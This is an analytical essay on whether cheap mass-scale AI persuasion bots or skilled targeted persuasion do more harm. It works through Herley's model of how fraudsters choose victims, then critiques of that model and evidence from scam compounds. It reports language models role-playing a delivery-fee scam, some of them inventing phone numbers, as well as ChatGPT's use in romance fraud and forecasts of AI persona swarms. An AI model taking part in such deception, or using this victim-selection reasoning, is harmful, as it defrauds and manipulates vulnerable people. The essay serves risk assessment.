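# Cheap persuasive bots in large numbers versus skilled, targeted persuasion: how to judge which does more harm

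## The comparison and the quantities it depends on

Mass persuasion and targeted persuasion are two ways to spend a budget on getting strangers to hand over money, join a cause or change a vote. In mass persuasion, an operator sends the same message to a very large number of people, or has the same simple conversation with them, and continues with the few who respond. In targeted persuasion, the operator picks a small number of people, researches them and works on each one. Both are much older than AI, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made them cheaper. A bank's fraud team or a regulator with limited staff has to decide which deserves more attention.

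A *weak bot* is an automated persuader that persuades few of the people it contacts but costs very little per contact. An everyday example is the "free item, just pay delivery" scam on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which the seller lists patio furniture for nothing, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten off-the-shelf language models play this seller in 1,200 simulated conversations, asking for a $70 fee. The buyer, played by the same model, paid in 737 of them (61%), and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. All the simulated buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, so the 61% doesn't estimate how many real people would fall for the scam. The cost matters more here, because the labour of talking to every buyer has traditionally held back frauds this small.

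*Targeted persuasion* puts effort into chosen individuals, through research on them, tailored messages or skilled operators. In a typical romance fraud, someone builds an online relationship with a lonely person over weeks, then mentions an investment or an emergency. This takes staff. Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that traffickers have forced hundreds of thousands of people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The staff now use AI as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. The effort put into each person therefore separates the two strategies more cleanly than the use of human labour does.

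### The harm formula

A single product covers both:

> harm = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who succumb × loss per victim

A person engages by replying, clicking or otherwise entering the conversation, and succumbs by doing what the operator wants. The political scientist John Zaller made a similar distinction in 1992, when he described persuasion as first receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took up that distinction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* because most studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance, among participants already paid to pay attention. When they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two statements to the bot, so more than 99% dropped out before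 persuasion could begin.

Suppose a weak bot contacts 10 million people and persuades 1 in 20,000, who each lose $4,000, while a skilled team approaches 200 people and persuades 1 in 10, who each lose $100,000.

| (invented figures) | Weak bot | Skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| Share who engage | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Share of those who succumb | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
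| Victims | 500 | 20 |
| Loss per victim | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $2 million | $2 million |

The two totals are equal, and a change in any one row makes them differ in proportion. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported on a romance-scam experiment in which bots got people to install a dubious app 46% of the time and humans 18%, a ratio of about 2.5. If a better talker raises the skilled team's success among those who engage by that ratio, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2, the team has 50 victims and takes $5 million. If the weak bot improves by the same ratio across its 50,000 conversations, it also takes $5 million. A measured gain in conversational skill therefore doesn't show which kind of operation does more harm unless we know which will use it.

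Raising one of the four quantities can also lower another. The second 10 million people may be harder to fool than the first, a larger demand scares some people off, and platforms can spot a flood of similar messages more easily. It is therefore unsafe to double one quantity and assume the others stay the same. The formula omits cost because the attacker bears it, but cost determines how many people the attacker pursues, and models of the fraudster's profit start from that relationship.

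### What counts as harm

Two operations that take the same total amount of money can do very different damage. The bot harms 25 times as many people, but the team causes the worst individual losses, since $100,000 may be someone's entire retirement savings and $4,000 usually isn't.

Both the bot and the team also waste the time of people who lose no money. The bot bothers 9,999,500 such people and the team 180. If dismissing an unwanted message takes ten seconds, the bot wastes nearly 28,000 hours, worth about $560,000 at $20 an hour, or more than a quarter of what it steals. The team wastes half an hour. Nuisance on this scale is already ordinary. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports that Consumer Reports found nine in ten Americans have come across a cyber scam.

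A stricter view counts the manipulation itself as a harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It notes that on many accounts manipulation does some harm regardless of the outcome. By that standard, the 49,500 people who talked to the bot and kept their money were also harmed. A fake delivery fee is easy to classify as manipulation. Political argument is much harder to classify because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, a persuader can mislead by selecting true facts.

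### Money, violence and votes

The formula fits money best. Every victim adds to the total, and two losses of $4,000 make $8,000.

Violence is different because one recruit can be enough to cause serious harm, so the mea­sure that matters is the chance of getting at least one. The word *radicalisation* covers both adopting extremist beliefs and moving to extremist violence, but this paragraph concerns only the move to violence. If a recruiter approaches *n* people and each independently has a chance *p* of turning violent as a result, the chance of at least one recruit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With invented values of 200 people and 1 in 500, the recruiter can expect 0.4 recruits and has a 33% chance of at least one. With ten times as many approaches, the expected number rises tenfold, to 4, but the chance of at least one only roughly triples, to 98%. Average loss is also a poor guide, since one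 attacker may hurt nobody and another may kill dozens.

In an election, a small shift across many people can matter, but only if it exceeds the margin of victory. Chen and colleagues scaled up their advertising trial to 130 million American adults and estimated that it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming that a conversation durably persuades about 5 people in 100. That is one vote for every 2,300 adults who see the advertisement, which would not change the result of a national landslide but could decide a close state. They put the cost at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional campaign advertising, which was far easier to scale. The estimate relies on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. It is also generous in one respect, because it assumes that the effect measured in a survey would be just as large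 in the real world. Deeply converting twenty people yields only twenty votes, so a targeted campaign would have to aim at people who sway others, such as donors or election officials.

### Where the disagreement lies

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), a forum essay that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, is an early statement of the worry. Barnes thought the effects of persuasion on existing social media were "probably overblown". She argued from evolution that our ancestors had plenty to lose from being easy to manipulate, so a short exchange with an untrusted stranger shouldn't change what people do in important ways. She was more concerned about influence built up over time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and although no propagandist has enough staff to befriend everyone, a machine might be able to.

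Barnes sketched three such machines. After some months, a companion bot would influence the opinions of about half its users as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner does. About half of an assistant bot's users would trust it over their friends on questions they couldn't check themselves. About half the people who talked to a "highly competent" persuader would trust it above all their other sources, even after being warned that it might be lying. Barnes gave these bots a 30%, 30% and 15% chance, respectively, of becoming feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called these "very made-up numbers". They are useful as one informed person's guess. A commenter objected that the essay focused on exotic bots, when censorship and propaganda that were much cheaper and twice as effective would be dangerous enough without any new kind of machine.

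Three positions have since taken shape.

Some researchers see the danger in volume. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas that coordinate with little human oversight and fake a public consensus, though they also expect these swarms to tailor their messages. Much of this is still a forecast. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components are already emerging, but fully autonomous swarms have not yet been proven to be in wide use.

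Others see the danger in tailored persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a back-and-forth exchange lets a system adjust its manipulation to each reply, and that long acquaintance lets it manipulate someone in steps too small to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar shift in concern from broadcasting misleading content at scale to flattery and emotional exploitation, and calls for more research under realistic conditions.

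The third position is that both are overrated. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* (2026), a literature review posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that it is hard to change minds in a short encounter, that the dangers of one-off persuasion are overstated, and that long-term dependence on AI companions is a greater concern. Sceptics of AI propaganda add that most of it never reaches the people it would need to persuade.

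In the formula, the first camp focuses on the number of people contacted, and the second focuses on the share who are persuaded. The sceptics expect nearly everyone to have only a tiny chance of being persuaded. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people a given attempt would work on and whether the attacker can find them.

### Susceptible people, viable targets and base rates

A *susceptible person* is someone whom a given attempt would lead to the intended belief or act. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the person and the attempt. The most suspicious of Squire's four types of simulated buyer, which refused to send money to strangers, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the scam, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three. But the same buyer paid in all 24 conversations where one of two models, Kimi or DeepSeek, supplied an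 invented phone number.

A *viable target* is a susceptible person from whom the attacker would gain more than the attempt costs. Someone who would lose $70 to a fake delivery fee is a viable target for a bot that spends a few cents on the conversation, but not for a human worker who would need three weeks to get the same $70. Cheaper conversation can therefore create viable targets even if no one becomes more susceptible.

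How hard it is to find them depends on the *base rate*, which is how common a trait or outcome is in the whole population. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 people in a million are viable targets, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. An attacker has a method that correctly flags 90% of viable targets and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 of the 100 viable targets and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people on the attacker's list are worth pursuing. If 1 person in 10 were a viable target, the same method would produce a list in which 91% of the people were viable targets.

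Each of those 9,999 is an *attacker's false positive*, a person on whom the attacker wastes effort. A bank that used an equally accurate test to find customers who need protection would likewise send 111 needless warnings for every useful one. Unlike the bank, the attacker can avoid some of this waste by putting out bait and dealing only with the people who respond. In the marketplace scam, the buyer writes first, so the seller spends no effort on people who don't want free patio furniture.

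## Modelling which people a fraudster pursues

Most attempts at fraud fail, and the fraudster loses time or money on each failure. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) treated choosing whom to pursue as the same kind of problem as a surgeon deciding whom to operate on. The surgeon will operate on some people who don't need it and miss some who do, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Herley used this to work out how many people a fraudster should pursue and how many potential victims would escape as a result.

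### Ranking people by an imperfect score

The model has a population of *N* people, and a share *d* of them, the *victim density*, are viable targets. Pursuing a viable target always brings in a gain *G*, after deducting the cost of the attempt. Pursuing anyone else brings in nothing and loses the *conversation cost* *C*, which is what the fraudster spends on one person after first contact. The *gain-to-cost ratio*, *G/C*, is therefore the number of failures that one success pays for.

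A rich target is not necessarily a viable one. Herley remarks that everyone knows who the world's richest people are, but attacking them doesn't reliably make money. A thief who steals someone's banking password but can't move the money out irreversibly has also failed, and still bears the cost of the attempt.

The fraudster can't see who is viable but can see clues, such as where people live, where they work and which accounts they hold. Herley supposes that the fraudster combines these clues into one score per person, with higher scores for better prospects. In his main example, the scores of viable and non-viable people form two bell curves of equal width. The viable curve is centred on a higher score, but the curves overlap, so some viable people score lower than some non-viable people.

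Herley measures the ranking's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one. For 90% accuracy, the centres of the two curves must lie about 1.81 standard deviations apart. The paper gives 1.18, presumably because two digits were swapped, but that distance would make the ranking only 80% accurate.

### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

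The simplest way to use the score is to pick a cutoff and pursue everyone above it. The *true-positive rate*, *tp*, is then the share of viable people whom the fraudster pursues, and the *false-positive rate*, *fp*, is the share of non-viable people pursued. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

A *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, plots *fp* along the bottom and *tp* up the side. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that the fraudster pursues nobody, and ends in the top right, where the fraudster pursues everybody. If the score is worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal between the two corners, because each step down the list adds the same share of both groups. A useful score makes the curve rise steeply at first, while the list is mostly good prospects, and flatten as they run out. The area under the curve equals the accuracy figure,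 so a 90% accurate ranking has an area of 0.9.

On Herley's curve, a fraudster who pursues 1% of non-viable people reaches only about 30% of viable ones, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that the fraudster reaches 90% of viable people while pursuing few non-viable ones.

### How far down the list to go

The fraudster's expected return is the gain from the viable people pursued, less the cost of the others:

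> expected return = N × [d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C]

If the fraudster pursues everyone, both rates equal 1 and the return is positive whenever

> d > C / (G + C)

If 1 person in 100 is viable, pursuing the whole population is profitable only when a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. When failures cost almost nothing, as with ordinary spam, it is profitable at nearly any proportion of viable people.

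In most cases the fraudster does better by stopping partway down the list. Lowering the cutoff slightly raises *tp* by a small amount, which adds *N·d·G* times that amount to the takings. It also raises *fp*, which adds *N·(1 − d)·C* times that increase to the costs. Going further pays as long as the first sum is larger than the second. The ratio of the two small increases is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best stopping point is where

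> slope = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

When victims are rarer or the gain-to-cost ratio is lower, the fraudster does best at a steeper point on the curve, which is further left and means pursuing a shorter list of people.

Herley's worked example uses *G/C* = 9 and the 90% ranking. If a failure costs $1, a success brings in $9, and 1 person in 10 is viable in a population of a million, pursuing everyone breaks even, because 100,000 successes bring in $900,000 and 900,000 failures cost the same. The formula gives a slope of 1, and at that point on the curve the fraudster pursues 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the rest, for a profit of $572,400.

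If the density falls to 1 in 100 and everything else stays the same, the required slope rises to 11. The table shows the results at that stopping point (second row) and at others on the same curve.

| People pursued | Viable | Non-viable | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 1,175 | 1,336 | $9,239 |
| Top 1.6% | 3,400 | 12,870 | $17,730 |
| Top 2.7% | 4,256 | 22,523 | $15,781 |
| Top 16.5% | 7,917 | 157,069 | −$85,816 |
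| Everyone | 10,000 | 990,000 | −$900,000 |

The fraudster makes the most profit by pursuing 34% of viable people. The other 6,600 would also pay if pursued, but the next 856 of them are mixed in with 9,653 people who wouldn't, and pursuing that whole group would lose the fraudster nearly $2,000.

The tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, from 81,800 to 3,400. A factor of ten comes from having fewer viable people, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the fraudster's greater caution. The number of people the fraudster pursues falls about 15-fold, and profit falls about 32-fold.

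Mass and targeted persuasion are opposite ends of the same curve in this model. A fraudster moves towards the top right corner and tries nearly everyone when conversations are cheap and viable targets plentiful, but moves towards the bottom left and works on a few people when conversations are expensive and targets rare. Herley adds that when a fraudster tries nearly everyone, the nuisance to people who never pay may be many times larger than the sum stolen.

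### When victims are rare

The drop is much larger than 24-fold at lower densities. With a more generous gain-to-cost ratio of 100, the fraudster would pursue the following shares of viable people.

| Victim density | 90% accurate ranking | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 57% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.2% | 20.6% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 3.5% | 32% |

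In a population of 200 million, a density of 1 in 100,000 means 2,000 viable people. A fraudster with the 90% ranking would pursue about four of them. One passage of Herley's paper puts the number at 80, which doesn't match his own curves: 80 in 2,000 is 4%, roughly the rate for the 95% ranking. Elsewhere he correctly says that the 90% ranking finds "only a handful". If the density falls further, to 1 in a million, the number of victims drops by another factor of about a thousand, and the fraud is no longer viable as a business.

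The right-hand column shows how much a better ranking helps, but Herley argues that the fraudster faces a Catch-22 in building one. To learn which clues identify viable people, the fraudster needs many examples of people who paid, perhaps hundreds for a 99% ranking. In a population of 200 million, the 90% ranking supplies about 1.6 million examples at a density of 1 in 100, so the fraudster can quickly improve it, but only four at a density of 1 in 100,000. Accurate rankings are therefore easiest to build when viable people are common, which is when the fraudster needs them least.

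This argument assumes that fraudsters learn only from their own attempts. Herley defends the assumption by arguing that doctors and engineers gain by pooling their data, whereas a fraudster who shares a list of good prospects invites competition for them. He adds that victims of one advance-fee fraud may be more likely to fall for a second that promises to recover their money. A fraudster who could get the names of earlier victims would avoid much of the Catch-22, because someone else would already have found them.

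### Fraudsters with little money or too much confidence

Herley argues that even when the gain from a success is very large, a fraudster may go broke before getting one. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is viable and a success nets 1,000 times the cost of a failure (*G/C* = 1,000). Under the formula, the fraudster should continue until the next person on the list has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying. At those odds, 1,000 attempts produce no victim 36.8% of the time. If each attempt costs $20, the fraudster has then lost $20,000. Someone who starts with $10,000 runs out of money before the first success about 60% of the time.

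These probabilities are too high, because the 1 in 1,000 chance applies only to the last person on the list and everyone above is a better prospect. With the 90% ranking, the average success rate over the whole list is about 1 in 410, which lowers the two probabilities to roughly 9% and 30%. A 30% chance of ruin is still a good reason for caution, particularly as a fraudster who has failed 500 times can't tell whether the plan is flawed or they have just been unlucky.

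Herley therefore expects fraudsters to replace *G/C* in the stopping rule with the highest average number of attempts per success that they can tolerate. If that number is 20, the required slope in this example rises from 10 to 500, and the share of viable people whom the fraudster pursues falls from about 36% to 0.6%, even though the potential gain is unchanged.

A fraudster who is too optimistic also loses money. Herley describes one who believes the ranking is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate, expects a gain-to-cost ratio of 100 when it is 20, and thinks 1 person in 1,000 is viable when only 1 in 10,000 is. None of these errors looks absurd, but together they lead the fraudster to expect takings nearly 7,000 times too high. Outsiders who estimate the danger of a new kind of fraud from guesses about these three quantities can make the same mistake.

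### How differences between people protect them

So far, every viable person has been viable for the same fraud. Suppose instead that half of them would fall only for a fake inheritance and the other half only for a fake job. The fraudster must now run two campaigns, each with half the density of viable people, because those who would fall for the job offer are false positives in the inheritance campaign.

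In the example with 10,000 viable people in a million, a single fraud that worked on all of them would have 3,400 victims. With two kinds of victim, the slope for each campaign roughly doubles and the share of viable people pursued falls from 34% to 21.3%, or 2,130 people in total. With 20 kinds, the share is 1.96%, or 196 people. The number of victims falls about 17-fold even though the number of viable people, each campaign's costs and gains, and the quality of its ranking stay the same.

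Herley considers an extreme case with 10,000 kinds of fraud, each of which works on a different 1 in 10,000 people, so everybody is vulnerable to one of them. Yet with the 90% ranking and *G/C* = 20, fewer than 1% of people become victims under the most profitable strategy.

The protection depends on each new story requiring the fraudster to make a fresh attempt. An operator who offers a job to someone who has just turned down an inheritance, in the same conversation, can reach people susceptible to either story with little extra effort. This versatility could make a persuader more dangerous even if no single story became more convincing.

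It also follows from Herley's model that the most gullible people are safer when there are few of them, because the fraudster wouldn't earn enough from them to cover the cost of finding them. Many discussions of security assume instead that attackers always find the weakest target. If a warning campaign taught half of the 10,000 viable people to recognise the fraud, the number of victims would fall by more than half, from 3,400 to about 1,060, because the fraudster would also give up on many of the people the campaign hadn't taught. A new pitch that works on twice as many people would nearly triple the number of victims.

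### Why an implausible letter can pay

The title of Herley's paper refers to the advance-fee letter, also called a 419 scam after a section of the Nigerian criminal code. The scammer claims to need help moving millions of dollars out of the country, promises a share, and then asks for one fee after another. On a website that catalogued such emails, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named another West African country. Naming Nigeria is odd, because the country was already associated with scams, and people who can invent stolen millions could surely also invent an address elsewhere, such as in Switzerland. When Herley typed "Nigeria" into Google in May 2011, "Nigerian Scam" was among the five suggested searches.

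He explains that sending the first email takes almost no effort, but everyone who replies takes up hours of the fraudster's time, and those who back out at the last moment take up the most. The email's wording is the fraudster's main chance to influence who replies. A ridiculous story puts off anyone who has seen it before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative. The few who remain are the most likely to pay. This is *self-selection*, in which likely victims reply and everyone else ignores the message, so the fraudster doesn't have to sort them.

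A comparison with invented numbers shows how this can be profitable. Two letters each go to 10 million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 is viable. A success nets $2,000 and a failed correspondence costs $20.

| (invented figures) | Plausible letter | Far-fetched letter |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 600 | 200 |
| Other people who reply | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Net gain from successes | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
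| Cost of failures | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit | −$800,000 | $380,000 |

The far-fetched letter puts off two-thirds of the viable people but still makes money, because it puts off 99% of the others. Its advantage comes entirely from that difference, since a letter that put off two-thirds of both groups would still lose a third as much money as the plausible letter. The advantage also depends on correspondence being expensive. With these figures, the plausible letter earns more if a failed conversation costs less than about $8.

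Herley infers from the wording of real letters that their senders are very sensitive to false positives, and therefore that the business is more precarious than people assume. This inference depends on his explanation of the wording being right, and his only test of that explanation was the count of countries.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The most thorough criticism of Herley's argument comes from the anthropologist Radu Umbres, in *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, published by Cognition and Culture. He thinks its weakest point is that Herley counted the letters people send but had no figures on which ones bring in money. Inexperienced scammers might be sending huge numbers of Nigerian stories that hardly ever work, while a small number of other letters earn most of the profit. The Nigerian story would then be "the weapon of the weak scammer", who has no better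 idea and hopes to get lucky once.

Umbres also suggests how the story could survive without any filtering. Some early fraudsters in Nigeria did well, and their friends and relatives copied them. This would explain why the other countries in the letters are mostly Nigeria's neighbours, where family and ethnic ties cross the borders. Nigerian gangs also have a practical reason to keep the story in Nigeria, because some victims travel to check that the deal is genuine, and a convincing meeting would be harder to stage in a country such as Romania. Umbres once heard of a gang that received an American "partner" in government offices, with one member posing as a minister.

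Another weakness of the catalogue is that it can contain only emails that someone recognised as fraudulent, so more convincing letters are less likely to appear in it. Later archives have the same gap. Falade (2023), in *Trend and Emerging Types of "419" SCAMS*, read 1,300 emails that people had reported in May 2023, sorted them into 27 types and noted that they contain only the bait and don't show whether anyone replied. The most common type, with 195 emails, was still the business proposal that asks for help in moving a large sum abroad. Some types had been absent from the archive for May 2019, including threats to release a compromising video. Senders therefore do take up new stories, which makes it less likely that they are blindly repeating an old formula, although new stories can also spread by copying.

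Others have suggested different reasons why obvious scam letters are so common. Digitopoly's *Why don't scammers say they are from somewhere else?* (2012) proposed that a gullible reader who has seen many crude letters may be drawn to one that looks more unusual, so the crude letters would help the better ones. Miles and Pyne's *The Economics of Scams* (2017) derived the opposite effect from an economic model, in which failed attempts by clumsy fraudsters put people on their guard before a skilled one reaches them. If so, police who catch only the clumsy fraudsters may increase the number of victims. Neither idea is backed by data that would settle the matter, but under either one, bad letters could be common without being profitable.

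Umbres proposed testing Herley's explanation by checking whether many fraudsters outside Nigeria pretend to be there. If they do, despite the inconvenience, mentioning Nigeria must help them. The available evidence on where fraudsters live comes from a different fraud, in which a supposed buyer sends a fake payment notice for goods advertised on Craigslist. Jakobsson and Choo, in *Are Nigerian Scams From Nigeria?*, reported that almost all the fraudsters they dealt with wanted the goods shipped to Nigeria. Park, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Scambaiter*, traced 965 internet addresses and located 50.3% in Nigeria and 37.6% in the United States. These findings fit Umbres's simpler view that many fraudsters really are in Nigeria. They can't settle the question, because these buyers had no reason to say they were in Nigeria, and one asked for the goods to be sent to a son in California.

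To test the argument directly, researchers would randomly assign similar people to receive either a plausible or a far-fetched letter, continue the correspondence with everyone who replied, and compare how many in each group went on to pay. No such experiment seems to have been published, perhaps because ethics committees would object to letting deceived participants pay. Several studies do test parts of the argument.

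The first part, that an obvious fraud puts most people off, is well supported. Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to pick the main risk in each. Participants did best on the two traditional Nigerian letters. On the four emails that imitated targeted fraud, such as replies to a Craigslist advertisement, between 42% and 63% gave answers that the researchers classed as naive. In *Creative Persuasion*, where participants wrote phishing emails for others to judge, messages that offered a deal, such as a lottery prize, were among the most likely to be deleted.

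Some evidence also suggests that people who respond differ from those who don't. George, Teunisse and Case (2020), in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, gave 219 psychology students a questionnaire on gullibility and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. Those who clicked on a link had scored significantly higher. But the study didn't compare believable emails with absurd ones, and people who click on a link won't necessarily send money.

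A Craigslist study is the clearest field demonstration that an unattractive offer can filter who responds, though the people it selected were fraudsters. To study them without bothering honest buyers, Park and colleagues advertised used goods for slightly more than the price of new ones. Over three months, 1,376 advertisements drew 13,215 opening messages that the researchers' filter classed as fraudulent, and no legitimate user paid for anything. Sensible people stayed away, as they must for Herley's argument to hold. The fraudsters replied because they were using automated tools or weren't reading closely, not because they were gullible.

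The most important question is whether people who answer a far-fetched letter are especially likely to pay. The closest data come from *It's All Over but the Crying* (Modic and Anderson, 2015), which surveyed 6,609 readers of a BBC website about ten kinds of internet fraud. The last column of the table shows how many people lost something for every 100 who reported responding.

| Fraud | Found it plausible | Responded | Lost something | Losers per 100 responders |
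|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee letter | 66 | 146 | 57 | 39 |
| Lottery win | 78 | 172 | 78 | 45 |
| Phishing | 272 | 917 | 202 | 22 |
| Fake auction | 359 | 407 | 325 | 80 |
| Counterfeit goods | 427 | 404 | 223 | 55 |
| Fake virus scan | 549 | 427 | 63 | 15 |

If implausibility by itself selected better victims, the frauds at the top should have the highest ratios. The advance-fee letter, which the fewest people found plausible, has a higher ratio than phishing and the fake virus scan but a much lower one than auctions and counterfeit goods. This is weak evidence against Herley, since the frauds differ in many ways besides plausibility. For example, someone who responds to a fake auction is already trying to buy something, while someone who answers a letter may only be curious. The respondents also chose to take part after reading an article about fraud, most had degrees, and "lost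 something" could mean time or hope as well as money.

The survey also casts doubt on the idea that only believers reply, because for several frauds more people responded than found the offer plausible. Modic and Anderson suggest that some of these people were too optimistic about the outcome. Someone who replies to a dubious letter on the off chance may drop out when the first fee is due, which would make them the kind of false positive the letter is supposed to keep away.

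Jakobsson and Yen accept that deterring all but the most gullible probably still works for some frauds, "or scammers would have stopped this practice". That reasoning is weaker if beginners keep copying a method that fails. They also believe that realistic frauds are replacing the self-filtering kind. For example, *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of messages that phone users had reported as spam, describes "wrong number" texts that open with a casual question or the tone of a friend. A reply can lead to *pig butchering*, a long fraud in which someone befriends the victim before proposing a fake investment. Such an opening does not put off sceptics, so the fraudster must either sort people later in the conversation or hold conversations with so little effort that sorting hardly matters.

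## Finding out how vulnerable people are selected in practice

Few real fraudsters score everybody in advance and pursue the people with the highest scores, as Herley's fraudster does. Some message strangers and sort the ones who answer, some buy a list from a company that has already done the scoring, and some run a service that lonely people choose to join. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can also come to treat susceptible people differently without anyone planning it. An assessor has to look for each kind of selection in a different place.

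### Sorting people during the conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how scam compounds sort people. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The compounds ran pig-butchering scams, which the researchers call romance baiting because the usual name dehumanises the victims.

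Scammers begin by messaging large numbers of strangers, through wrong-number texts and profiles on dating sites and social media. When someone replies, the scammer has a few exchanges to learn the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. A trafficked worker from Malaysia said the team then used the answers to decide whether to continue.

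Scammers want to know how much money a person has and how receptive they are. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or don't warm to the invented character. This is close to Herley's definition of a viable target. Neither a lonely student with no savings nor a rich sceptic would qualify.

The people who pass get daily messages from a low-level worker for weeks or months. Once they trust this worker, senior staff have to take over. They introduce a fake investment platform, often let the victim withdraw a small profit, and then press for larger sums. Insiders said this last stage was too important to leave to beginners, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

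An example with invented figures shows why an operator benefits from dropping people early. The operator messages 50,000 strangers, and 1,000 reply. The operator can ask all 1,000 some early questions and continue with the best 100, or continue with everyone.

| (invented figures) | Cost per person | With early questions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | $0.01 | 50,000 people | 50,000 people |
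| Early questions | $1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weeks of conversation | $100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pressure from senior staff | $300 | 10 | 20 |
| Victims, who lose $8,000 each | | 5 | 10 |
| Profit | | $25,500 | −$26,500 |

The early questions eliminate half of the people who would have paid, but they save $90,000 in conversation costs. If conversation cost less than about $42 per person, the operator would earn more by keeping everyone who replied.

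Most of the labour in a real compound also goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the division's human resources personnel. They found that 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, worked on first contact and building trust. The other 13% handled the final extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems, so fewer than 13% of the staff specialised in extraction. The paper's summary presents the 87% as a fact about scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division.

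Records from another worker show how many people the first stage can reach. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, according to the Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a student in Indonesia and a security guard in Poland, which suggests that nobody was choosing people by wealth before contacting them.

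Most of the 50,000 people must have received little more than an opening message. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even if he had talked with 100 new people every day, he would have reached only about 3,000 in a month, or 6% of the total. If each conversation had lasted the full four days, he would have reached about 750, or 1.5%. An estimate of harm that treated all 50,000 as targets of skilled manipulation would be far too high.

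Gressel and colleagues found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so people who had escaped or been freed are probably overrepresented. For safety, the researchers also relied on notes instead of recordings. The Associated Press investigation *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) had a broader base, listing interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers, as well as tens of thousands of leaked files.

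Evidence from scammers' software supports the same conclusion. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, a report by the non-profit C4ADS, examined products that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One worked like a sales department's customer database, letting scammers track targets and pass them to one another. Another tracked emotional shifts in targets' replies, probably so that managers could check whether workers were meeting their quotas. C4ADS worked with the Associated Press, so the two investigations aren't fully independent. OpenAI, which can see how scammers use ChatGPT, has separately described a common pattern in which scammers contact targets, stir up their emotions, and then take their money.

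Some compound workers choose people before writing to them. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes Okindo, a Kenyan who searched property websites for American estate agents and approached dozens a week, posing as a wealthy investor. Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from compounds. Estate agents advertise their contact details and have a business reason to answer a rich stranger, so they presumably reply more often than people picked at random. Okindo approached far fewer people than Koorimannil, whose rate was more than 11,000 a week.

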